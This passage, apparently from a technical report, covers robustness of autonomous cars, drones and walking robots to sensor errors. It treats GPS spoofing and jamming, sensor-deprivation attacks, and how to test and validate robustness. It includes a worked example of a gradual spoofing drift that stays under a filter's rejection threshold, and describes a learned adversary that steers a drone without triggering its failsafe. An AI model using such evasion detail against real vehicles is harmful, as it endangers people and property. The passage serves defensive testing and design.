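The nine crashes do not show how often this happens. NHTSA suspects there were more, because limits in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for them. Nobody has published how many miles FSD covered in glare or dust. The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

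People can also blame poor visibility for a crash before investigators have established the cause. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of a Californian freeway at night in October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Flares and flashing lights may have confused the cameras, but investigators have not confirmed this, or that FSD was active.

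The usual attack models describe rain and dirt poorly. The attacks in TORCS changed every pixel by at most a few percent, whereas a splash of mud changes only some pixels, but changes them completely. The mud also stays on the lens until somebody cleans it. A policy that withstands small changes across the whole image may still fail when mud hides a pedestrian, so this kind of obstruction needs to be tested separately.

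Jalopnik argues that radar would help, since glare and dust hardly affect it. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, said vision had become so good that radar only added noise. In the few seconds when the sun blinds the cameras, even a noisy radar may be the only sensor that still detects the car ahead. Musk's claim may still be true on average, because cameras work well most of the time and a poor second sensor can cause false alarms.

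## Drones: false position, motion and image data

Unlike a car, which can brake if it can't detect the road, a drone has to keep balancing on its own thrust, so it needs constantly updated estimates of its tilt, speed and position. No single sensor measures all of these, so the flight software combines data from several.

### From sensor readings to one estimate

Most drones estimate their position, heading and speed with a Kalman filter, a program that alternates between prediction and correction. The inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures rotation and acceleration hundreds of times a second, and the filter adds up these readings to predict how the drone has moved. The filter then corrects the prediction with readings from slower sensors. A satellite receiver supplies the position, a barometer the altitude and a magnetometer the heading, while a camera pointed at the ground can supply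 the horizontal speed. Drones that fly without satellite signals often use visual odometry, which computes the drone's movement from the changes between camera images.

At each correction, the filter compares the actual reading with the one it predicted. The difference, called the *innovation*, is often the only sign that a sensor is wrong. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, updates its estimate 400 times a second, and its failsafe lands the drone if the innovation stays above a threshold for more than one second (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024, *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*). By then, the controller has acted on about 400 suspect estimates. A shorter wait would cause more false alarms, because isolated bad readings are common.

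A learned policy usually replaces the controller but not the filter, so it receives the same false estimate a conventional controller would.

### Tracing a false position

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a drone hovers at its target. Its satellite receiver reports a position five times a second, and the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each report. Its IMU has no error. Then an attacker's signal shifts every report five metres east.

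1. The first false report differs from the prediction by 5 metres, so the filter moves the estimate 0.5 metres east.
2. The controller tilts the drone to the west to correct this apparent error. It runs 80 times before the next satellite report arrives.
3. The drone moves 0.5 metres west. The IMU measures this movement correctly, so the estimate is back at the target, but the drone is not.
4. The next report is 4.5 metres from the estimate, and the cycle repeats with a shift of 0.45 metres.

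If the drone follows each correction promptly, it is 2 metres off target after one second and 4.6 metres off after five. The operator's map shows it hovering in the right place throughout. A single false report would move it only half a metre, and later correct reports would bring it back.

Many filters reject a report if the innovation is too large. A limit of 3 metres would block this attack, but it would not block an attack that starts with an offset of zero and increases it by 1 metre per second. Each report adds 0.2 metres to the offset, and the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the reported position, so the innovation levels off at 2 metres. After a minute, the drone is 58 metres from its target and the filter has not rejected any reports. Real filters usually correct their speed estimate as well, which makes the innovation from a steady drift even smaller.

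False tilt data acts faster. If the tilt estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, a drone meant to hover level leans 10 degrees and accelerates sideways at 1.7 m/s². After two seconds, it has moved 3.5 metres and is still gaining speed.

### Lost signals and counterfeit ones

Some of these errors occur without an attacker. Visual odometry adds up thousands of small movement estimates, so their errors accumulate into drift. Vibration can exceed an accelerometer's range. Buildings can block satellite signals, leaving the filter to rely on its other sensors. If only the IMU is left, a constant accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of about 22 metres after 30 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

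Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with a stronger one. The effect is much like that of a building blocking the signal, but it can cover a whole region. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver report a false position as if it were valid. Both are possible because the real signals are so faint. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs, and they travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground.

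### How common satellite interference is

The best records of GPS interference come from airliners. Latvia's state air navigation company registered 26 cases in its airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). From January to May 2026 it registered 510, 4.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

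Counts of affected flights are far higher. Governments in the Baltic region told the International Civil Aviation Organization that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025 (TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*). In April, interference affected 27.4% of the region's flights. The airline association IATA found that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024 (AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference*). A researcher Hunt interviewed counts about 900 affected flights a day worldwide.

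Such numbers vary widely depending on who is counting. On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. Dutch air traffic control confirmed that seven flights approaching Schiphol had problems and said jamming was the likely cause. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) also cites a tracking site that counted around 50 aircraft. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* reports that another analyst, who included parts of the neighbouring countries, counted about 80.

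All seven Schiphol flights landed safely. Airliners can also navigate by ground-based transmitters and inertial systems, and their pilots can ask air traffic control for help. A small drone has few of these alternatives. The aviation figures therefore show that false or missing satellite positions are routine in some regions, but not how often they bring down a drone.

Besides affecting the map, false positions from spoofing can set off ground proximity warnings in aircraft at a safe altitude, according to Hunt. Ron Hay, who heads the international federation of pilots' associations, fears that pilots will stop trusting these warnings.

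### When a sensor stops measuring

In a sensor deprivation attack, the attacker changes a sensor's settings so that it stops taking new measurements. Unlike a spoofer, the attacker doesn't have to keep transmitting, and has little control over what the autopilot receives instead. When Erba and colleagues used this attack on the IMUs of several flight controllers lying still on a table, some IMUs sent nothing and others sent a constant value. One of these values was so extreme that the software calculated that the controller was flipping over.

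They then simulated the possible effects with ArduPilot. The drone flew in a straight line at a height of 50 metres, and its IMU data was wrong for just one second. They repeated each case 11 times:

| What the autopilot received | Outcome | When the failsafe reacted |
|---|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | 11 landed safely | After 5.0 s on average |
| A constant default value | 11 crashed | After 1.2 s |
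| Random values | 8 crashed, 3 completed the route | In 3 flights, after 1.8 s on average |
| Nothing | 11 crashed | Never |

With the default value, the failsafe reacted to the fault almost as soon as its one-second rule allowed, but every flight still crashed. On average, the drones that crashed hit the ground more than four seconds after the attack began. The autopilot therefore had correct readings again for about three seconds before impact, but could not recover.

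The last row is probably the most useful to a designer. The failsafe checks for disagreement between predictions and readings, but some controllers stop computing estimates without IMU data, which may leave nothing to compare. A simple timer that checks when the last reading arrived would cover this case.

Erba and colleagues also trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to decide when to suspend the IMU. In simulation, it steered the drone to the left or right of its route without triggering the failsafe. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained an adversary to choose when to block commands to a simulated quadrotor, and it crashed the quadrotor with every controller they tested.

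In the only demonstration in actual flight, a small Crazyflie drone fell to the ground after its IMU was suspended. ArduPilot and the Crazyflie's software are conventional autopilots, so these experiments do not show whether a learned policy would handle a corrupted estimate better.

### Racing drones with imperfect estimates

Learned policies have achieved their most impressive results in drone racing, where they fly without satellite positioning. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first such system to race at the level of human champions. Swift combines visual odometry with a network that finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image. Because the software has a map of the track, each gate it recognizes helps correct drift in the odometry. A Kalman filter merges the two sources, and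 a small policy network turns the result into commands for thrust and rotation.

A policy trained only in an idealized simulator did poorly on the real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position, and compared that position with the drone's own estimates. The perception errors were largely random, so the statistical model they fitted to the differences produces a range of plausible errors instead of a single value. They added this model to the simulator, along with a similar correction for the physics, and continued training the policy there.

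Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent and two because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks. Their error model covers the errors this drone made on this track during the recorded flights. This makes it much more realistic than noise drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution, but it gives little information about errors outside those recordings.

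Later systems had no such recordings. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that was competitive against a champion pilot in an arena with no motion-capture data for tuning. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) banned external tracking and limited each drone to one camera and an IMU. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) presents one team's entry, which reached 43 km/h in the main time trial and earned podium places.

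The winner in April 2025 was much faster. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report that it reached 102 km/h and beat three human world champions. Their policy commands the motors 500 times a second. They trained it with large random variations in the physics but, unlike Swift's, without simulated perception errors. Co-author Guido de Croon explains in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the training did not need to simulate vision because the policy receives an estimated state from a separate system.

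The drone's tolerance of bad data therefore came mostly from its estimator. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which corrupted the estimate and caused several crashes. Bahnam and colleagues changed the estimator to use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the measurement differs too much from the prediction. The estimator then also gives more weight to the camera. One policy succeeded in two of four flights without this change and in all three with it. The explanation is convincing, but the count alone is weak evidence, since a drone with a 50% success rate would complete three flights in a row one time in eight.

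Electrical interference in a cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in ten recorded flights. The drone crashed in two of these flights, once when the camera failed completely and once with 75% of the images corrupted. In the latter flight, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through a gate before crashing. In another flight, it completed both laps with half of its images corrupted.

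Three checks made this possible. The gate-detection network finds no gates in the damaged parts of an image. A second program discards corners that don't fit the expected shape, and the Kalman filter rejects positions too far from its prediction. All three work well against meaningless data. An attacker could instead use an image that looks normal but shows the gate slightly to one side, though nobody tried this in these races. The gates are 1.5 metres wide inside and the drone is about 30 centimetres across, so an error of 60 centimetres is enough to make it hit the frame.

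In MonoRace, the policies succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, and their simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. But the simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision-based estimates. A close match in lap times is therefore not enough to validate a simulator.

Natural sensor errors can still defeat some of the best racing drones. By January 2026, the fastest autonomous lap was 12.03 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), but the human pilot MinChan Kim won the final. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 when the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher from the losing team told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can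 affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors enough to make the drone lose control.

### Training with knowledge of the attack

Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, designed a learned drone controller specifically for false sensor data. During training, a simulator knows exactly which readings are false and by how much. ARMOR uses this information to train the policy, then trains a second network to manage without it:

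1. The simulator falsifies a sensor, for example by shifting the satellite position by 5 metres.
2. A network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation rates. It also receives privileged information, namely which sensor is under attack, which values are false, the size of the error and its duration.
3. The teacher compresses all this into a summary of 20 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain they are. To make the summary informative, its training also requires it to identify the type of attack and reconstruct its input.
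4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that receives only this summary. The reward favours approaching the goal and penalizes tilting and abrupt commands.
5. The policy then stays fixed, and a student encoder learns to imitate the teacher's summary from the last 200 states, without the privileged information. Its training also penalizes any difference in the commands that the policy derives from the two summaries.
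6. In use, the student supplies the summary and the policy flies the drone.

The student can learn, for instance, that a reported jump of 5 metres is suspicious if the drone's speed did not change. This use of history resembles the memory that helped walking policies in simulation, but the student learns from direct examples of the right answer instead of by trial and error.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with two other methods. HRP (hybrid recovery policy) switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilizing controller. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) is a form of adversarial training. The attacks included satellite positions that drifted by up to 20 metres, oscillating gyroscope errors of up to 90 degrees and random heading errors of similar size. A flight counted as a success if it ended within 5 metres of the goal. Each cell gives the success rate and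 then the crash rate:

| Attacked sensor | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 40% / 50% | 82% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Gyroscope | 32% / 60% | 78% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| Accelerometer | 30% / 50% | 80% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| Magnetometer | 62% / 15% | 92% / 0% | 94% / 0% |
| Optical flow | 46% / 30% | 83% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Satellite position, gradual attack | 58.5% / 22% | 63.2% / 18.4% | 80.7% / 0% |

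In the first five rows, ARMOR is only 2 to 7 percentage points ahead of adversarial training. Dash and colleagues do not report how many flights each percentage is based on, so some of these differences may be due to chance. ARMOR reached a similar reward in half as many training steps, and without attacks it flew as well as a conventional controller.

ARMOR's advantage over RARL was much larger against attacks missing from training. After training only on false satellite positions, ARMOR succeeded in 60% of flights with a falsified gyroscope and never crashed, while RARL never succeeded and crashed in 60%. When the training and test attacks were swapped, ARMOR succeeded in 70% of flights and RARL in 5%. When an attack falsified two sensors at once, ARMOR succeeded in only 50% to 55% of flights and crashed in up to 10%.

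The design is probably weak against slow attacks. If the simulation runs at 50 steps a second, the student's 200 states cover four seconds, whereas some of the satellite attacks lasted up to a minute. After the first few seconds of such an attack, the student's history contains only false positions, so it has no correct one to compare them with. The results partly support this concern, since ARMOR's average position error was 0.1 metres in the ordinary satellite test and 3.2 metres under gradual attacks.

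The attacks followed preset patterns such as drifts and oscillations, and no adversary searched for the errors that would hurt ARMOR most. Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on only one simulated quadcopter and left flights on a physical drone to future work.

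## What simulated tests show about failures in the field

An engineer who uses simulated tests, such as those of Dash and colleagues' drone controller, to predict whether a robot will fail in use has to consider three questions separately. The first is whether at least one allowed observation error makes the robot fail (*existence*). The second is how often such errors will occur in use (*frequency*). The third is whether the real robot would respond to them as the simulated one does (*validity*).

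One successful attack proves that some observation error within the allowed limit can make the simulated robot fail. If an attack fails, such an error may still exist, and only a certificate can rule it out. None of these results measures how often harmful errors occur in the field. An adversary that topples a robot in every run picks a harmful error every time, but the same error might arise by chance once a day or once in a thousand years.

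### What a thousand passes prove

Suppose a robot passes 1,000 independent trials with random errors. If its failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*.

If each trial is 20 seconds of walking, 1,000 trials amount to 5.6 hours, and the bound still allows a fall about every two hours. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that if a car company considers one accident worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, it would have to test for at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

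The bound also holds only for errors drawn the same way as in the test. The simulated ANYmal could complete 1,000 trials of random pushes without falling and still fall every time under a learned adversary. If only one random trial in 16,000 contains a harmful sequence of pushes, the robot has a 94% chance of passing all 1,000, but an adversary that has learned the sequence can produce it in every run.

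Errors in the field differ from those in both the random and the adversarial tests. Tilt estimates tend to be worst when a robot slips, so harmful combinations could be much more common in the field than in the random trials, and the failure rate could be well above 0.3%.

### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the failure most likely to occur by chance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. They argue that almost any vehicle can be made to crash in a simulator, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment. Knowing which crashes are likely is therefore more useful than having a list of possible ones.

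The tester first needs a model *p*(*x* | *s*) of how likely each disturbance *x* is in state *s*. Disturbances can include sensor errors, wind and the movements of other people. If they are independent from step to step, the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of the individual likelihoods. The search maximizes this product among sequences that end in failure. It uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

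- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus at the end if the system has failed
- −*d* at the end if it hasn't, where *d* measures how narrowly it escaped

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so more likely sequences receive a higher reward. If the bonus for causing a failure is large enough, a sequence that causes one always scores higher than one that doesn't, and the search can then look for more likely failures. An ordinary adversary with a limit of 3 degrees can use an error of 0.1 or 2.9 degrees without penalty, whereas here the larger error reduces the reward more.

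Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that runs two systems in parallel and looks for failures in one that do not occur in the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The developer of a walking robot could compare the old and retrained policies in the same way to check whether retraining has introduced a weakness.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search could change how the pedestrian walked, the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, or both. The most likely collisions it found involved almost no sensor error.

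In one scenario, the pedestrian kept walking. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it braked too late. The researchers knew that their conventional, rule-based controller had this flaw, and the search exposed it. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian moved towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. Such collisions don't help a designer much, so the researchers suggest counting only those for which the car is responsible.

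In this example, changing the braking rule would help more than buying a better sensor, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that each measurement error is drawn independently from a bell curve. At any one step, an offset of two standard deviations is then 0.14 times as likely as no error. An offset that lasts 50 steps is about 10⁻⁴³ times as likely as 50 steps without error, so the search would never select it. If the offset comes from a badly calibrated sensor, however, it is drawn only once, and its relative likelihood is 0.14 for the whole drive. A tester who models sensor errors as independent will therefore overlook lasting ones, however good the search is.

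The reward can also prevent the search from finding any failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to produce only those and never cause a crash. Testers usually prevent this by giving the adversary a hint, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian, but a good hint isn't always available. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks with rare rewards, found failures without a hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

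Even a perfect search for the most likely failure does not give the overall failure rate. Suppose the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million. Together, the others are 100 times as likely as the one the search finds.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives an estimate of the overall rate. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. After *n* trials, the estimated failure rate is

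P̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ₜ × *p*(*x*ₜ)/*q*(*x*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is 1 if trial *t* ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a certain pattern of tilt errors occurs in one walk out of 1,000, and the robot falls in 10% of those walks and never otherwise. The true rate is then one fall per 10,000 walks. A tester produces the pattern in half of 1,000 simulated walks and sees 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. With ordinary random trials, the tester would need about 500,000 walks to see 50 falls.

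The method's estimates are correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If the tester leaves out a second harmful pattern, the estimate excludes the failures it causes, and the tester can't detect the omission from the result. If the test includes that pattern very rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few far too high. An adversary that always repeats its best attack can't be used for this estimate because it leaves out every other condition.

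### Learning where failures are likely

To choose *q* well, a tester needs to know roughly which starting conditions lead to failure, but a good controller fails so rarely that testing it yields few examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the controller's own training. Early versions of the controller fail often, and the researchers assume that the final version fails under similar conditions. They trained a network *f*(*x*) on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition *x*.

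The predictor served two purposes. To find a failure quickly, a program draws many starting conditions, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails. To estimate the failure rate, the program draws a condition *x* from the usual distribution *p*(*x*) and keeps it with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted risk. The kept conditions then follow a distribution *q*(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*).

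The square root of *f* gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. A condition with a 1% risk is kept a tenth as often as one that always leads to failure. With *f* itself, it would be kept only a hundredth as often, and the rare failures from low-risk conditions would get very large weights.

The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing posture and fails if it falls. The results were:

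| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

(The first two rows are medians over five controllers. The last two give the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.)

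For the humanoid, guidance made finding a failure about 3,100 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for every important way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure. A claim that an adversarial method is thousands of times faster is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task was measured.

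Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so even a random test of that length could easily have missed its failures. Random tests also could not rank 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid controller, because those 36 never failed. The guided method picked one that was more than three times as reliable as their average.

The main risk is that the final controller fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. The predictor would then assign a low risk to those conditions, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. Running that many episodes is possible in a fast simulator but hardly practical on a new robot whose failure rate is unknown.

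Their adversary chose only tracks and postures, not false sensor readings. An engineer could apply the same method to observation errors by including, for example, each sensor's offset and delay in *x*. The hard part would be finding *p*(*x*), which requires measuring how the robot's sensors err in use.

### Accelerated tests of automated cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to test automated cars in simulated traffic. The other cars normally behave as in recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. The program records how likely the manoeuvre would have been in ordinary traffic and weights any crash accordingly.

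Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing that happens in traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore trained it only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second. In a related experiment, this filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data.

Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway:

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Adversarial traffic |
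|---|---|---|
| Drives | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per drive, unweighted | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Drives needed for a margin of error of 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Adversarial traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, so each crash was given an average weight of about 1/20,000. After weighting, adversarial and ordinary traffic gave the same crash rate, and the adversarial method needed about 1/2,100 as many drives. But the comparison can't be very precise, because 234 million ordinary drives at this rate include only about 37 crashes.

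A test that produces more crashes doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. In one unsuccessful variant, the network generated its own training data as it learned. The crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate was too low, possibly because the network concentrated on some kinds of crash and missed others.

The study calls its estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic. They are correct for real roads only if that traffic and the simulated car are realistic. The researchers also drove a real automated car among simulated cars on two test tracks. The steering, brakes and road were real, but the other cars existed only in a computer, so the test does not show whether the car's cameras would detect real ones.

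### Do simulated rankings hold on the robot?

Errors in the simulator affect both frequency estimates and searches. But a simulator with inaccurate scores might still show which of several policies is best. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested this with walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They ranked policies from different stages of two training runs by several simulated scores and compared these rankings with those on the physical robot.

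Thirteen policies had to step in place on a flat floor. Five others had to cross foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, which the simulation replaced with pushes of up to 20 newtons on the feet and ankles. For these five, the researchers used two measures of performance: one covering posture, joint motion and stability, and another covering only how upright and steady the torso was. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as on hardware, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order:

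| Simulated score | Stepping in place | Obstacles, full measure | Obstacles, stability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | negative | – | – |
| Reward in a matching simulation | below 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Reward under a learned attack | below 0.25 | – | – |
| Worst-case estimate | up to 0.55 | 1.0 | up to 0.9 |

The simulation ranked the five policies perfectly by general walking quality but misleadingly by stability, which matters more for falls. Validating a simulator for walking quality therefore does not guarantee that it is valid for stability.

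Scores under the learned attack, which applied forces to the body similar to those in the ANYmal study, predicted the hardware ranking slightly worse than scores from the undisturbed simulation did. This is a reason not to choose a policy for everyday use by its score under attack, but it is little evidence about robustness because nobody attacked or pushed the physical robots in that test. The policies may also have been too similar to rank reliably, since most came from late in training.

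The worst-case estimate in the last row is Khor and Weng's own method. It starts from *q*(*s*), the share of time the simulated robot spends in each state *s*. A program then shifts these shares towards states with low reward, which gives a new distribution ρ(*s*), and computes the average reward under ρ. The limit on the shift is

Σₛ ρ(*s*)²/*q*(*s*) − 1 ≤ *k*

The program only reweights states that the robot has already visited. A policy that walks steadily loses little from this reweighting, while one that occasionally wobbles loses more, even if both have the same average reward. The result differs from the worst-case return under an attack, because an attack can make the robot fall in ways that the visited states don't include.

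The estimate did better than the plain simulated reward, but the evidence is weak. The values of 0.55 and 0.9 are the best over a range of settings for *k*, and the paper gives no way to find the best setting before the hardware test. Even if *k* had been fixed in advance, two unrelated rankings of five policies have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

Khor and Weng also offer a proof that their estimate ranks policies at least as well as the plain reward. The proof assumes that shifting weight towards bad states makes the reward less variable, which is false when failures are rare. If a robot earns a reward of 1 in 99% of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.0099. Raising the weight on the zeros to 20% increases the variance to 0.16. The method may still be useful, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

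### Simulators tuned to the robot

If the simulator responds differently from the robot, an engineer can adjust the simulator using recordings from the hardware. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, do this in stages. They model single motors, then hang the robot in the air and swing its legs at gradually increasing frequencies. A search program adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and offset, plus one delay shared by all joints, until the simulated legs follow the recorded motion. A robot with 12 joints has 49 of these parameters. They test walking on the ground only after this step.

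Hanging the robot up keeps unknown contact forces out of the measurements. The resulting policies worked on three main robots and ten others, even though training did not randomize the joint dynamics. This is good evidence that the simulated legs respond correctly to motor commands. It does not show that the simulated sensor errors, which the researchers still modeled as independent noise, match real ones.

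*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compares how often each joint angle, joint speed and command occurs in recordings of the real robot walking and in simulation. This avoids lining up the two runs moment by moment, which is difficult because small differences quickly grow. A search program adjusts the simulator to bring the distributions closer, and the policy then trains further in the adjusted simulator.

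This method worked well on a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a spring tied to one hind leg. The program learned a correction for the affected joint from about four minutes of recorded walking. The original policy drifted more than two metres off course in four-second trials at one metre per second, and it failed completely when commanded to walk sideways in one direction. After retraining, it walked in every direction with errors of at most about half a metre.

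The method failed on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it was told to walk backwards. The hardware data therefore contained no valid examples of backward walking, so the simulator could match all the useful recordings and still be wrong about that motion. The program found no simulator settings that reproduced the fall, and policies retrained in the adjusted simulator had the same failure.

Adding recordings of the falls doesn't solve this. Dao and Fern explain that a robot can fall in many ways after losing its balance, so there is no clear pattern to match. The program could also match the data by making the simulated robot fall for a physically absurd reason.

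Tests of adversarial robustness have the same problem. An attack drives the robot into unusual states just before it falls, but most hardware recordings come from successful walking. A close match between simulator and hardware in ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate under attack, just as accurate lap times in the MonoRace simulator were weak evidence about crashes.

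A simulator that closely matches the real robot over short intervals can also mislead. In one of Dao and Fern's tests between two simulators, a neural network learned corrections by comparing the simulated robots one control step at a time. Policies retrained with those corrections performed worse than the original policy. Engineers should therefore compare simulated and real behaviour over at least the time it takes an observation error to cause a fall.

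### Hardware tests for a simulated robustness claim

A developer might claim that a walking robot withstands tilt errors of up to 3 degrees because no simulated attack within that limit toppled it. Different parts of this claim need different hardware tests:

| Assumption | Test on the robot | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors stay within the limit | Compare the tilt estimate with motion capture while the robot starts, turns and slips | Larger errors, or errors that last longer than the simulated ones |
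| The robot responds as in simulation | Add false readings too small to cause a fall, and record how far the body tilts | The real body tilts much farther, or recovers more slowly |
| The attacks do not topple it | Repeat the attacks with the robot in a safety harness, on several surfaces | Falls, or a need for the harness |
| The simulator ranks policies correctly | Run the same attacks on several policies | A different order from the simulated one |

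Tests with small errors are particularly useful because every run gives a full record of the robot's movement, whereas a fall test shows only whether the robot fell. They also avoid damage. The tester can increase the error gradually and compare the trend with the simulated one before the robot is likely to fall.

The tester should write down the simulated predictions before the hardware test, including the error at which the robot starts to fall. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the simulator afterwards until it matches the hardware results. In Shi and colleagues' ANYmal attacks, simulation and hardware agreed at 2 and 3 degrees. More runs, in random order and mixed with random errors of the same size, would show how reliable that agreement is.

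Hardware tests can't directly confirm that failures are very rare. Even 59 runs without a fall show only that the failure rate under those test conditions is below 5%, with 95% confidence. But an engineer can separately measure how often a harmful error occurs and how often such an error causes a fall.

Suppose sensor records from normal operation contain a particular error pattern once every 50 hours. An engineer reproduces it 20 times on a robot in a harness, and the robot falls 6 times. The best estimate is one fall from this cause every 167 hours. With only 20 runs, the 95% range for the fall probability is wide, from 12% to 54%, or one fall every 90 to 420 hours. Observing six such falls in ordinary operation would take about 1,000 hours.

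The calculation assumes that the harness tests put the robot in situations similar to those in which the error occurs in use. If the error mostly occurs on wet stairs, tests on a dry floor will give too low a number. The calculation also covers only the patterns that the engineer knows about. An adversarial search in simulation can suggest more patterns to look for in the records, and any found in the records are worth testing on hardware, even if the simulated robot survived them.

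## Whether and how to make robustness a condition of deployment

A rule that a robot must be "robust to sensor errors" is too vague to test, and whether a robot passes can depend on the details the rule leaves out. The ANYmal robot in Shi and colleagues' study, for example, passes a test with false orientation readings alone but fails if the test also allows false velocity commands.

### The parts of a testable requirement

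Suppose a factory wants a four-legged robot to walk through its pump halls and read the gauges. The table sets out a requirement that a tester could check. All the values in it are invented.

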